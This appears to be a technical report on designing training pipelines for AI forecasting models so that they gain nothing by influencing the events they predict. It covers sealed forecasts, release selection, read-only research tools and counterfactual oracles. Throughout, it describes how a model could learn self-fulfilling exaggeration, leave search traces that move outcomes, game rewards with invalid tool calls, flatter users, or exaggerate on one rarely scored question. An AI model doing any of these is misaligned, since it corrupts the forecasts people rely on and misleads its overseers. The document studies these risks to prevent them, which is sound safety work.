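Weights should move only from the training system to the public one, on release day. Training on the published checkpoint's answers is a less obvious danger because it looks like ordinary supervised learning. For example, a team might fine-tune the next model to imitate the public forecasts from last month that scored well. If some of them scored well because people acted on them, the next model learns to make more forecasts like those.

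Forecasts from the model in training and the published model need separate storage, and every rollout needs a label showing which checkpoint made it and who could read it. The reward program can then reject public rollouts. The model in training may still find a published forecast while searching the web. Supplying that forecast with the question is better than leaving the model to find it by chance, because otherwise the model can improve its score by guessing what the public checkpoint predicted.

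User feedback can undo the separation even if nobody scores the public forecasts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had also launched the update partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

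That case didn't involve forecasting, but user ratings of a forecasting model would also carry information about outcomes. A trader who buys shares on a forecast and makes money will probably rate it well, whether the forecast only predicted the rise or helped cause it. Training on these ratings would therefore reward the model for influencing outcomes.

### How choosing a release can reward influence

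The separation most often fails when the team picks the next release. If the team promotes the checkpoint that was most accurate after publication, and that checkpoint was accurate partly because its forecasts changed events, the team has selected for influence, even though no gradient rewarded it.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Two checkpoints are equally good at foresight, but on strongly influenceable questions one answers 0 or 1 and the other gives an honest 0.5. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the first checkpoint gains 0.15 on each of these questions. The team publishes each checkpoint's forecasts on a separate set of 10,000 questions and keeps the checkpoint with the better average score. The table assumes that single-question scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 due to luck.

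| Share of questions that are strongly influenceable | Advantage in average Brier score | Chance that the team keeps the exaggerating checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.0015 | 70% |
| 2% | 0.0030 | 86% |
| 5% | 0.0075 | 99.6% |

On resolved questions, the advantage reverses. If the same kind of event has a probability of 0.5 when nobody reads a forecast, answering 0 or 1 has an expected penalty of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5. The exaggerating checkpoint therefore loses an average of 0.25 per question instead of gaining 0.15.

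In consequence-invariant training, Bengio and colleagues require developers to choose which model to publish using only measurements from the training run's fixed dataset, not the accuracy of live forecasts.

Selection affects any single release much less than training does. A team that picks one of four checkpoints each month makes 12 choices a year, and it can only choose among habits that training has already produced. But the effect of selection can build up if each run starts from the last checkpoint chosen. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles* gives an extreme example, in which an algorithm scrambles a model's parameters whenever it fails at a task and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. If run for long enough, this algorithm should produce a model whose behaviour also secures success on future tasks, if such a model exists. Another commenter suggests asking whether a procedure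 makes a model with a given property more likely to emerge. An auditor can apply this to the release process by asking whether a checkpoint that influences events would be more likely to get published.

The decision to keep or replace the current release can also reward a model for influencing events. Suppose the published checkpoint gives a forecast of 1 on a question that would otherwise be a coin toss, while a sealed candidate gives 0.5. If the published forecast makes the event 90% likely, the published checkpoint has an expected penalty of 0.10 and the candidate 0.25. A team that compared live scores would keep the old model. The team can avoid this by fixing the release date in advance. It can still withdraw a release early for faults it can see without checking outcomes, such as abusive answers or missing probabilities.

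Live comparisons can mislead even if no forecast changes an event, because a model also affects what people ask it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives an example in which one model's answers encourage its users to try harder tasks, which lowers its average performance below the other model's. The same could happen with forecasts. In an invented case, model A has a Brier score of 0.10 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones, and model B scores 0.12 and 0.24. A is better at both, but if 70% of A's questions are hard and only 30% of B's are, A has the worse average, 0.184 compared with 0.156. Giving both models the same questions removes the problem.

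### Experiments with selection and swapping

The idea that selection can lead a model to act on an incentive it had not acted on in training is older than these pipelines. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested it on very small models in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change a system causes in the data it will later receive. They call the incentive to cause this shift hidden if the system would benefit from it but its learning algorithm doesn't lead it to pursue that benefit.

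In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. In the second test, the model plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so a model passes if it defects.

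Models trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The scoring rule stayed the same, but the models often learned to give up immediate reward for an easier future. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

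Selection favored cooperative models even when it used only one round's score. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a model that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current score already includes the benefit. Selecting forecasting checkpoints by a month of live accuracy could similarly favor those that influence events, because a checkpoint that tends to do so will have done it all month.

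Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the models through separate copies of the environment, so if a model makes later steps easier, the model that takes its place benefits. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten models and selection after every step.

In their third experiment, a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Swapping had no significant effect on those changes. The researchers think it was unsuitable because the copies grew different from each other, so the best behaviour in one no longer suited another.

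A forecasting developer can't make copies of the world. The nearest equivalent would be to publish one checkpoint's forecasts on sport and another's on weather, and score each checkpoint only on the other's subject. This would work only if forecasts in one subject didn't affect events in the other, which is doubtful for subjects such as interest rates and share prices. Sealing the candidates' forecasts is a simpler way to keep them from affecting the events they're scored on.

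Later work has tested the incentive more than the remedy. In the simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the immediate response. But it did worse on the paper's measures of whether it had changed users' preferences safely. The paper compared planning horizons, so it provides little evidence about selection. Nobody seems to have repeated the swapping experiment with a language model that forecasts real events. The 2020 results are a good reason to avoid automatically promoting checkpoints every day based on their live scores, but they are weaker evidence about a team that picks one of four checkpoints each month.

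### A release schedule

The schedule below is a proposal based on the daily cycle of FutureWorld, the live training system built by Han and colleagues. The dates are illustrative.

- **3 January 2027:** The developer sets aside 500 resolved questions from December, with news saved at the time. None of them is a question that the published checkpoint answered in public.
- **4–31 January:** The January run trains on its own sealed forecasts and saves a checkpoint every Sunday. An older checkpoint serves users.
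- **1–5 February:** The four saved checkpoints answer the 500 December questions, and the team chooses one.
- **8 February:** The chosen checkpoint replaces the published one, and the February run begins.
- **7 March:** The February run ends. Its release follows on 15 March.

| Data | January run | February run |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecast from 20 January, outcome recorded on 21 January | Yes, the rollout gets its reward | Only as a resolved question that the new model answers afresh |
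| Sealed forecast from 20 January, outcome recorded on 5 February | No, the run has ended | Only as a resolved question that the new model answers afresh |
| Public forecast from 20 January, outcome recorded on 21 January | No | As evidence when the new model answers the question, but never for a reward of its own |
| Public forecast from 10 February, outcome recorded on 11 February | No | No, but the next run may use it as evidence |
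| The 500 December questions | No, they are for choosing the release | Yes, with a new set for choosing the next release |
| Users' ratings | No | No |

Bengio and colleagues would fix the whole dataset before a run begins. That is impossible if outcomes arrive every day, so the schedule relies on the seal instead. FutureWorld trains on only about a quarter of its suitable questions, so the developer can reserve some of the rest as a new selection set.

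The December questions have two weaknesses. Later checkpoints may have learned more during training about what happened in December, although FutureWorld limits this by excluding the text of search results from what the model learns to produce. Testing with saved news also doesn't measure how well a checkpoint searches. To measure that, the team could have all four checkpoints make sealed forecasts on the same open questions, much as Han and colleagues tested nine checkpoints on one day. The team should leave out questions that the published checkpoint has answered, since its forecasts may have changed those outcomes.

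Five hundred questions are too few to tell nearly equal checkpoints apart. If the difference between two checkpoints' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a gap of less than 0.009 could easily be luck. All the training in the 2025 Polymarket experiments by Turtel and colleagues improved the average score by only 0.025. A simpler rule is to release the last checkpoint unless it does clearly worse than the current release on the December questions. The team then makes fewer choices that could favour influence by accident.

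### What the separation costs

Under this schedule, the published model's training is 8 days old at release and 43 days old when its successor comes out. The published model can still search current news, but it lacks any forecasting skill the copy in training has gained since.

The coding-tool company Cursor, by contrast, trains the model its users are working with. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes serving a model to users, turning their reactions into rewards and releasing an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor also trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on fresh data from users. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

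A forecaster probably loses less by giving this up, because its forecasts can be scored against events, whereas a coding assistant depends on its users to judge its work. Jackson and colleagues also want frequent releases so that the training data come from the current model, but a separate training copy generates its own rollouts, so it doesn't need users for this.

Jackson and colleagues' training system originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. FutureWorld closes a similar loophole by giving the lowest possible reward, −1, to a rollout without a valid probability. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users help expose such tricks, because people who want to get work done are hard to fool. Users are less likely to expose a forecast that influences its own outcome. For example,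 depositors who withdraw their savings after reading a forecast of a bank run, and then see the bank fail, have no reason to complain about the forecast.

The greater loss is users' questions, which may be quite different from FutureWorld's, since those all come from its chosen websites. The developer can recover much of this loss by copying users' questions, with their permission, into the sealed training set and leaving out the answers and ratings. Someone has to remove any mention of earlier forecasts, such as "you said 70% yesterday". Many questions will also lack a clear deadline or resolution source, and the developer would have to add what is missing or drop the question.

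Running two systems also takes more computing. FutureWorld generates 2,000 rollouts a day solely for training. Adding that many to a public service that handles 10,000 questions a day with one rollout each would increase its rollouts by 20%, not counting the computing needed for the updates themselves. Han and colleagues ran their experiments on only two A100 graphics processors, but their models were small.

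## Restricting research tools to reading

Sealing forecasts and separating checkpoints don't restrict what a model does while it researches. A forecasting agent is a model that uses tools, such as web search, during its rollout, and some tools let it affect the world before it gives a forecast. For example, an agent asked whether a company will announce a merger by Friday might email the press office to check. The email could prompt the announcement, and training would then reinforce both the email and the forecast.

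Comparing rollouts within a group gives little protection here. In the earlier example, the comparison increased the reward for the rollout that turned a No into a Yes. The developer therefore has to limit what the tools can do.

### Sorting tools by what they can change

| Tool | What it can change | When training on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Posting, trading, emailing, creating accounts, submitting forms | The event itself, or what other people know and do | Remove |
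| Running code with network access | All of the above, since a program can send the same requests | Cut the connection |
| Live search, page requests and data services | Logs, page-view counts and search statistics | Restrict or replace |
| Search and reading over a stored copy | Nothing outside the developer's own computers | Keep |
| Running code without network access | Nothing outside the developer's own computers | Keep |

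An agent can still use code for calculations and simulations without a network connection. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues let the agent run Python for up to 10 seconds per call in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment with no network or local files. A developer who copies this setup has to install any code libraries in advance, because the agent can't download them.

Some data services require an account or a key. The developer can hold the key and give the agent a tool that only sends queries, so the agent doesn't need to sign up or control a general web browser.

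### Why reading can leave a trace

The web's technical standard separates requests to read from requests to change something. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) defines a type of request as "safe" if the sender neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, but POST, which websites use to submit forms, is not. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) is the current version of the standard.

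A safe request can still have effects. In a discussion of a related standard, Rose quoted a passage under which the sender "cannot be held accountable" for effects it didn't request. In an early discussion of the web standard, Kaphan, writing from Amazon, excluded log entries from the definition of a side effect but called the distinction fuzzy, since someone could write a program that made financial transactions based on the length of a log file. These rules settle who is responsible for an effect, but training reinforces whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone requested it.

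Reading a file can raise a download count. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the AI model-sharing site counts every GET request for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, as a download. An agent that opens this file to research the model's popularity therefore adds to the figure it is trying to predict. For datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the site merges all requests from one internet address within five minutes, so a burst of rollouts from the same address would count once.

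Even a search meant only to gather information could affect a question about search statistics. In its MiniBench tournaments for bots, Metaculus automatically creates and resolves questions from public sources that include Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. A hypothetical example is whether Google searches for a minor politician's name will be higher this week than last week. An agent would naturally start by searching for the name, which could add to the searches being counted.

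The number of searches could be large. Ye and colleagues used 16 rollouts per question in *AlphaBet*, and their untrained model made 12.4 tool calls per forecast in testing. At that rate, 16 rollouts would make about 200 calls per question. The calls in *AlphaBet* went to a stored archive, and some were for reading articles or running code. The table shows how 200 live searches could affect the outcome if Google counted them all. It assumes that weekly searches for the name normally change by 0% on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, so the chance of a Yes without the agent is 50%.

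| Usual searches per week | Increase from the agent | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 51% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 98% |

Training could reward a rollout for adding to this. Suppose the name usually gets 4,000 searches a week, and one rollout makes 50 searches on top of the group's 200. Those 50 searches raise the chance of a Yes from 69% to about 73%. If that rollout forecasts 0.8 and the group's average is 0.7, its expected gain under the earlier formula for relative reward is 2 × 0.1 × 0.043, or about 0.009.

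The real effect is probably much smaller. Google filters out most automated activity and repeated searches by the same person, and shows terms with few searches as 0. It also adds random noise, which matters most for rare terms. If the filters removed 99% of the agent's searches, the chance of a Yes in the last row would fall to 51%. But Google acknowledges that some automated searches stay in the data, sometimes deliberately, so that people trying to manipulate results don't learn they were detected.

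Removing duplicates also helps less when many separate agents research the same question. Metaculus's main spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, and one search from each would look like searches by 173 different users. The simplest fix is to reject any question whose resolution source counts the kind of request the agent makes.

People can also read the traces an agent leaves when it requests a page. Hugging Face offers some organisations logs of individual requests for their models and datasets, with the time and type of each request. A company that noticed a burst of requests for its page on product recalls might guess that someone expected a recall. If the company acted on that guess, the agent's reading would have affected the event it was forecasting.

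A search can even reveal a sealed forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) ask their agent to attach its current probability and evidence to every tool call. Their questions had already resolved, so these notes could not affect the outcomes. On open questions, the developer would have to remove the notes before a request went to an outside search service. The query text can also reveal the model's reasoning. A GET request puts that text in the web address, from which it can leak into access logs (InfoQ, *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests*, 2026).

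### Live tools, with or without a proxy

Developers can restrict research in four main ways, listed here from loosest to strictest.

| Setup | What a rollout can still affect | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live web with a list of permitted tools | Logs, counts and statistics, plus anything a permitted tool changes unexpectedly | Tools that act |
| Live web through a proxy that blocks writes | Mostly logs, counts and statistics | Pages that need a login or a form |
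| A copy of the web up to a set time | Nothing outside, if the developer hosts the copy | Later news and pages nobody saved |
| Fixed documents | Nothing outside | The choice of what to look up |

*Do Your Own Research* gives an example of the loosest setup. Its agent could search the web, read pages, consult past versions of Wikipedia articles, pull financial and economic data, and extrapolate trends, but it had no tool for posting or trading. Afifi and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with eight rollouts per question and at most three searches per rollout. Because a live search could have returned the answers to these questions, they blocked certain websites, checked dates, and used a language model to judge each result for leaks.

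Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. It also raised the share of rollouts that ended in a forecast from 79% to nearly 100%. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. Both scores were worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question without doing any research.

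The better calibration doesn't show that live search helped either, because a version trained without search improved by a similar amount, from 0.170 to 0.103. The drop in searches would leave fewer traces on open questions, since each group of eight rollouts would make about 18 attempts instead of 30. But Afifi and colleagues found that the trained model retried less often after the filters removed its results. A model that learned to retry less because a filter blocked its results might search too little on the unfiltered web.

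Live training doesn't need these filters. Two example rollouts show how much they could remove. Both concerned whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and both had a cutoff of 11 June. The trained model tried to open an article dated August 2024, almost two years before the cutoff, and the filter rejected it. Claude Opus 4.5 got no results from two of its three searches. It also tried to read a Wikipedia article, but a filter rejected the page because it mentioned 18 June.

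The list of permitted tools also determines which evidence the model gets. Afifi and colleagues hid market prices during training. Hiding them from a live model would stop it from reading prices that its own earlier forecasts had moved. In testing, hiding the price worsened Brier scores by about 0.04 for the Qwen models and by 0.055 to 0.075 for the frontier models. These losses are several times larger than any improvement they measured from training.

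A proxy is a program between the agent and the web that checks each request. It can refuse logins, submitted forms and unlisted websites, even if the agent finds a way to misuse a permitted tool. Allowing all GET requests and blocking all POST requests is too crude, because some search services use POST for ordinary searches, and a badly built website may cancel a subscription or record a vote when someone opens a link, which sends a GET request.

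The rule also needs updating for a new type of request. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a safe request that can carry a block of text, as POST does. A proxy that admits every "safe" request would let an agent send that text to any permitted site. It is better to approve each service separately and specify what the agent may send to it.

The page-reading tool needs a similar limit. An agent that can write its own web addresses can include a message in them, such as its forecast. Ye and colleagues prevented this in *AlphaBet* by letting the agent open only articles that its search had returned. A proxy could apply the same rule to the live web, but the agent could still put messages in its search queries, which would remain free text.

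A proxy can also save pages and reuse them. According to a guide from the publisher O'Reilly, the original website has no record of requests that a cache answers. If 16 rollouts open the same page, the website would record one visit instead of 16. The first visit still depends on what a rollout chose to read, so caching reduces the trace but doesn't remove it. None of the forecasting experiments described so far tested a proxy, so the case for one rests on this kind of reasoning.

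### A copy of the web

Giving the agent a stored copy of the internet can keep any of its requests from reaching the outside world. Since the small-model experiments described earlier, Levy has built a broader "cached internet" for training larger models on resolved questions. Its search tool covers Wikipedia and a news service, its page reader secretly fetches old versions from the Wayback Machine, and its financial and Google Trends data stop at the forecast date.

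Levy entered one of the trained models in Metaculus competitions in March 2026, and it won a few hundred dollars. A version with simple live tools did better than one limited to the archived tools, but Levy gives no scores for the comparison, so how much better is unknown. The result suggests that skills learned on archived tools carry over to live ones, and that users get worse forecasts if the published model has only the archive.

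*AlphaBet* used stricter search and reading tools, which returned only news articles stored in the developers' own collection and dated on or before the forecast date. The paper's proof assumes that neither the outcome nor the available evidence depends on what the model does, and this restriction helps satisfy that assumption. An agent on the live web could violate it just by searching.

A news archive alone provides much of the benefit of research. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the environment on which *AlphaBet* was built, Ye and colleagues tested 12 models with and without access to the archive. Access improved every model's Brier score, by between 0.096 and 0.197, and lowered the average from 0.762 to 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The market's prices scored 0.498, and part of the remaining gap may come from information that traders had and the archive lacked.

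The archive also limits which questions a developer can use. Ye and colleagues dropped 439 of 1,777 otherwise suitable training events (25%) and 148 of 378 test events (39%) because the archive had too little evidence or leaked the answer. Live training would avoid the leaks but not the gaps in coverage.

For open questions, the developer could save a new copy of the web pages every day. In a pipeline with FutureWorld's schedule, a crawler could save the day's pages by 19:00, and the rollouts could search only that copy from 20:00. *Forecast-Dojo*'s archive averages about 41,000 articles a day, so a daily news copy of that size seems feasible. The crawler would leave traces too, but they would be the same whatever the rollouts did, so training could not reward a rollout for them. This works only if the crawler chooses pages using a fixed list or the day's questions, not the model's past searches.

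A daily copy would miss anything published after 19:00, which matters for questions that resolve the next day. It would also miss most of the specialised pages that a live search might find. No published experiment seems to have measured this loss in live training.

### Fixed documents

The strictest option is to give every rollout the same documents and no research tools, as Mantic did in its backtest. For open questions, a separate frozen model could gather the documents first. Its searches would leave traces, but these would be the same for every rollout, and no training update would reward the searches.

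The drawback is that the model doesn't learn to research. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models, which allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Given the same evidence, the trained model's forecasts scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Switching to the trained model's evidence, while keeping the forecasting model the same, improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So about four fifths of the gain came from making better use of evidence, which a model could in principle learn from fixed documents.

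Training on fixed documents did worse in practice than this suggests. Ye and colleagues also trained the same base model with OpenForecaster's method, in which each question comes with up to five fixed passages. When they gave the trained model the archived tools, its Brier score on *Forecast-Dojo* was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731. It also made fewer tool calls, 8.3 per forecast instead of 12.4. On the FutureX benchmark, training improved its score from 0.612 to 0.583, while *AlphaBet* reached 0.528. The two methods also used different questions and rewards, so the fixed documents may explain only part of the difference.

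Levy's experience supports this. Training on prepared summaries improved forecasts up to a limit that depended on how much the summaries contained, and letting the model do its own research raised that limit. For training on open questions, a daily copy therefore seems better than fixed documents, since it blocks the same routes to influencing events and still lets the model learn to search.

### Whether a forecaster can be read-only

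Levy argues that forecasting is a safer use of AI than open-ended tasks partly because the model can be "read-only" until it gives its final answer. On the live web, the model is read-only only in the sense that its requests are "safe" under the HTTP standard, which means they don't ask the server to change anything but can still have side effects. For example, an agent that reads a file on Hugging Face can raise the file's public download count. Levy's cached internet doesn't fully remove such traces, because some of its requests still go to outside services that can log them. These traces are harmless if the question has already resolved, but may not be if it is still open.

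If the developer hosts the copy and the sandbox has no network, the claim holds for the research. The final answer is then the main remaining way to influence the event. Levy expects a model to give aligned answers when its reward is as simple as accuracy about what will happen. But that reward can still favour influencing the event if people read the answer before the event resolves, so read-only research has to be combined with backtesting or sealed forecasts.

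The published model can have looser restrictions than the one in training. If the developer never uses its results to train or select a model, the published model can have live search and page reading, so users get current information. Its searches may still leave traces that affect events, so it shouldn't be able to post, trade or send email either. The developer should also test each new checkpoint with the live tools before release, using sealed forecasts, because a model trained on a tidy archive may handle the open web badly.

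## Scoring only randomly withheld forecasts

With random withholding, a single model answers every question before the developer randomly decides whether to hide the answer and score it, or publish it and leave it unscored. Users see most of the forecasts, and the model learns only from those that nobody read. Sealing every forecast would leave users with nothing to read, and keeping a separate public copy of the model would let that copy's forecasts change the events that the sealed copy trains on.

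### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this design for an AI system that only answers questions. They call it a counterfactual oracle, and it works as follows:

1. The model gives an answer, o, about a future quantity, F, such as a company's profit.
2. A random draw hides the answer with some small probability, w. They call this an erasure.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and computes a score, S(F, o).
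4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the model gets a reward of zero and its run ends. Only then do people read the answer.

In the last step, the reward is final before anyone reads the answer, so nothing that readers do can change it. The whole rule is

R = I·S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is published. Since the draw ignores the answer, the expected reward is

E[R] = w·E[S(F, o) | hidden] + (1 − w)·0.

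With squared error as the score, this becomes

E[R] = −w[(o − E(F | hidden))² + Var(F | hidden)].

Nobody reads a hidden answer, so neither E(F | hidden) nor the variance depends on o. The model can shrink only the first term, so the best answer is o = E(F | hidden), a counterfactual forecast. For a yes/no question, F is 1 or 0, so this is the event's probability if nobody reads the forecast.

Exaggerating therefore no longer improves a model's score. In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a published forecast of 1 scores better than an honest 0.5. If the event has an even chance when nobody reads the forecast, a withheld forecast of 1 scores worse than 0.5, as in backtesting.

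Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a diagram with two versions of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the version where nobody reads the answer, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer to the reward through the version where people do.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a very small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the random draw hid the forecast, the companies earned their baseline profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If it didn't, each company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from hidden forecasts.

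Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The table shows why for a company with a baseline of 6. The self-consistent forecast, calculated for this report, is the solution to q = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q.

| Forecast | Profit if hidden | Profit if published |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (learned from hidden forecasts) | 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 (self-consistent) | 6 | 10.5 |

A perfectly trained network's forecast is too low by 30% of the baseline whenever people read it. Across all 26 companies, the mean squared error is about 19, which means a typical error of 4.4 on profits between 0 and 25. Whether readers would prefer a forecast of 6 or 10.5 depends on what they want it for.

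The experiment is weaker evidence about manipulation because its profits contain no randomness. A published forecast of 10.5 is exactly right and gets the best possible score, so the network could never have gained by exaggerating, even if the researchers had trained it on published forecasts. The experiment shows that training on hidden cases produces counterfactual forecasts, but the claim that it removes the reward for exaggeration depends on the derivation. Nobody seems to have tried random withholding on a language model that forecasts real events.

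### A random sample of ordinary use

Paul Christiano describes nearly the same procedure in more familiar terms in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally collect training data, train a system and deploy it. The data then go out of date, and some patterns in them don't hold once the system is in use. Christiano proposes continuing to train on a random sample of the cases the deployed system handles, chosen only after the system has acted. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the cases it is used for.

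Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's design as online supervised learning in which an "erasure" is the selection of a case for training. Training never stops, so the model can adjust as the world changes, although Dai warns that it might perform very badly until it does.

Random withholding has an advantage over the other sources of training questions because it samples the questions users actually ask, including awkwardly worded ones. The model also answers them with the same tools it uses for all other questions.

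The guarantee covers everything up to the model's answer, but not what happens afterwards. In the experiment with the companies, the network received the same kind of input whether or not people would read its forecast, and its published forecasts were still wrong.

Dai also points out that training may not produce a model that aims for what the score measures. Suppose a model has somehow acquired the aim of influencing events. If it exaggerates on every question and the developer withholds 10% of the forecasts, the exaggeration will show up in the scores of those withheld, and training will work against it. If it exaggerates on a single important question, there is a 90% chance that the developer will publish that forecast and never score it.

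### Zero reward or no update

One reader of the proposal objected to giving published forecasts a reward of zero, because the model's record would then contain good and bad answers with the same reward, and it might learn the wrong lesson or none. Another asked why the developer couldn't skip the update for those forecasts. The first reader agreed that this would solve the problem, but had gathered from talking to Armstrong that he thought the zeros would at worst slow learning down.

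Armstrong is right about the formula, because giving every published answer a reward of zero doesn't change which answer is best. In practice, the effect of these zeros depends on how the training software uses the reward. Under GRPO, if the developer publishes or withholds whole questions, every rollout on a published question gets zero. The group average is then also zero, so the question doesn't affect which rollouts training favours.

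Giving published forecasts a reward of zero harms training if the random choice to publish or withhold is made separately for each rollout. Suppose the event happens after a withheld rollout forecast 0.8 and a published one forecast 0.3. The withheld rollout gets −0.04, its negative squared error, and the published one gets 0, so the update favours the worse forecast.

A similar problem arises if a second model learns to predict the average reward and the software compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. If the average Brier score is 0.2 and the developer withholds 10% of questions, the average reward is −0.02, because forecasts on the other questions get a reward of zero. A very good withheld forecast with a reward of −0.04 then looks worse than average. These errors cancel out over many questions because the draw is random, but they add noise. If single-question Brier scores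 have a standard deviation of 0.2, the updates have roughly 1.9 times the variance they would have with skipping, so the model would need nearly twice as many questions to learn as much.

Skipping is therefore the better choice. It also avoids making publication attractive, since zero is the best reward that the Brier score allows.

### Withholding whole questions

A single draw has to decide whether all rollouts on a question are withheld, because publishing one can change the outcome that the others are scored on. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly rule out asking a second oracle the same question after the draw has hidden the first oracle's answer. Otherwise, the first oracle would score best by forecasting what happens once people have read the second oracle's answer. In a public service, a user who gets no forecast and tries again must still get none, whichever checkpoint handles the request.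 The developer can't apply this rule to other companies' forecasters.

The developer should also make only one draw per event, when someone first asks about it, and apply the result until the event resolves. Suppose users ask about the same election every day for a week. If the developer made a new draw each day, with a 10% chance of withholding the forecast, the chance that all seven forecasts stayed hidden would be one in ten million.

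Closely related questions also need to share a random draw, for the same reason that a developer has to seal them together. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows this because one erasure can cover several questions, with the reward being the sum of their scores.

Shared draws make the sample less varied. If 500 daily questions form 100 groups of five, a 10% draw selects about ten groups, and some subjects may go unscored for days. Medical researchers have met the same difficulty in choosing holdout sets, which are groups of patients whose doctors receive no risk score. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment prevents some of the illness that the scores predict, so a score retrained on those patients underestimates the risk. Training the next version on outcomes from a holdout set is one remedy. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction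 model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing these patients. One way is to draw whole hospitals or regions at random, but if those are unusual, the new score will fit everyone else less well.

Some forecasts are about what will happen if someone takes an action. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the forecast is randomly withheld. If a company runs a sales campaign only after reading an encouraging forecast, there will be no outcomes to score its withheld forecasts against.

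### Keeping the draw unpredictable

A developer might find it easier to withhold the forecast for every tenth question, or for every question asked on a Sunday, than to choose at random. The model could then learn to tell which forecasts will be scored. Under the Sunday rule, training would keep Sunday forecasts accurate but would not correct the model's behavior on other days, which are the only days when people read its forecasts.

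Drawing the random number after the software has saved the rollout prevents this, because nothing in the rollout can depend on a number that doesn't exist yet. Repeated questions are harder to handle. If Monday's draw still applies on Tuesday, and the model finds its own Monday forecast on a public website while searching, it can infer that its Tuesday forecast won't be scored. The developer can either remove the model's own forecasts from its search results or score only the first forecast on each event.

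Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose which forecasts to withhold. That seems right if the only concern is the model, but employees could also interfere. An employee who can repeat the draw could hide an embarrassing forecast or publish an impressive one. To prevent this, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the day's forecasts, as described earlier for embargoes, and then make the draw using public random numbers released an hour later. An auditor could repeat the calculation to check which questions should have been withheld.

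Withholding forecasts at random also keeps readers from inferring a forecast's content from its absence. If the developer tended to withhold alarming forecasts, readers could take a missing forecast as a warning.

### Exempting urgent questions

Few developers would want to withhold a forecast that a bank is about to fail, but the worst way to exempt such forecasts is to choose them by what they say. Suppose the developer publishes every forecast above 0.9, withholds a random 10% of the rest, and gives published forecasts a reward of zero. For an event with a probability of 0.7, an honest forecast has a one in ten chance of being withheld and scored, with an average penalty of 0.21, so its expected penalty is 0.021. A forecast of 0.91 is never penalised, so training teaches the model to raise false alarms. If the developer instead leaves published forecasts out of training, false alarms don't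 earn a better reward, but training doesn't correct them either.

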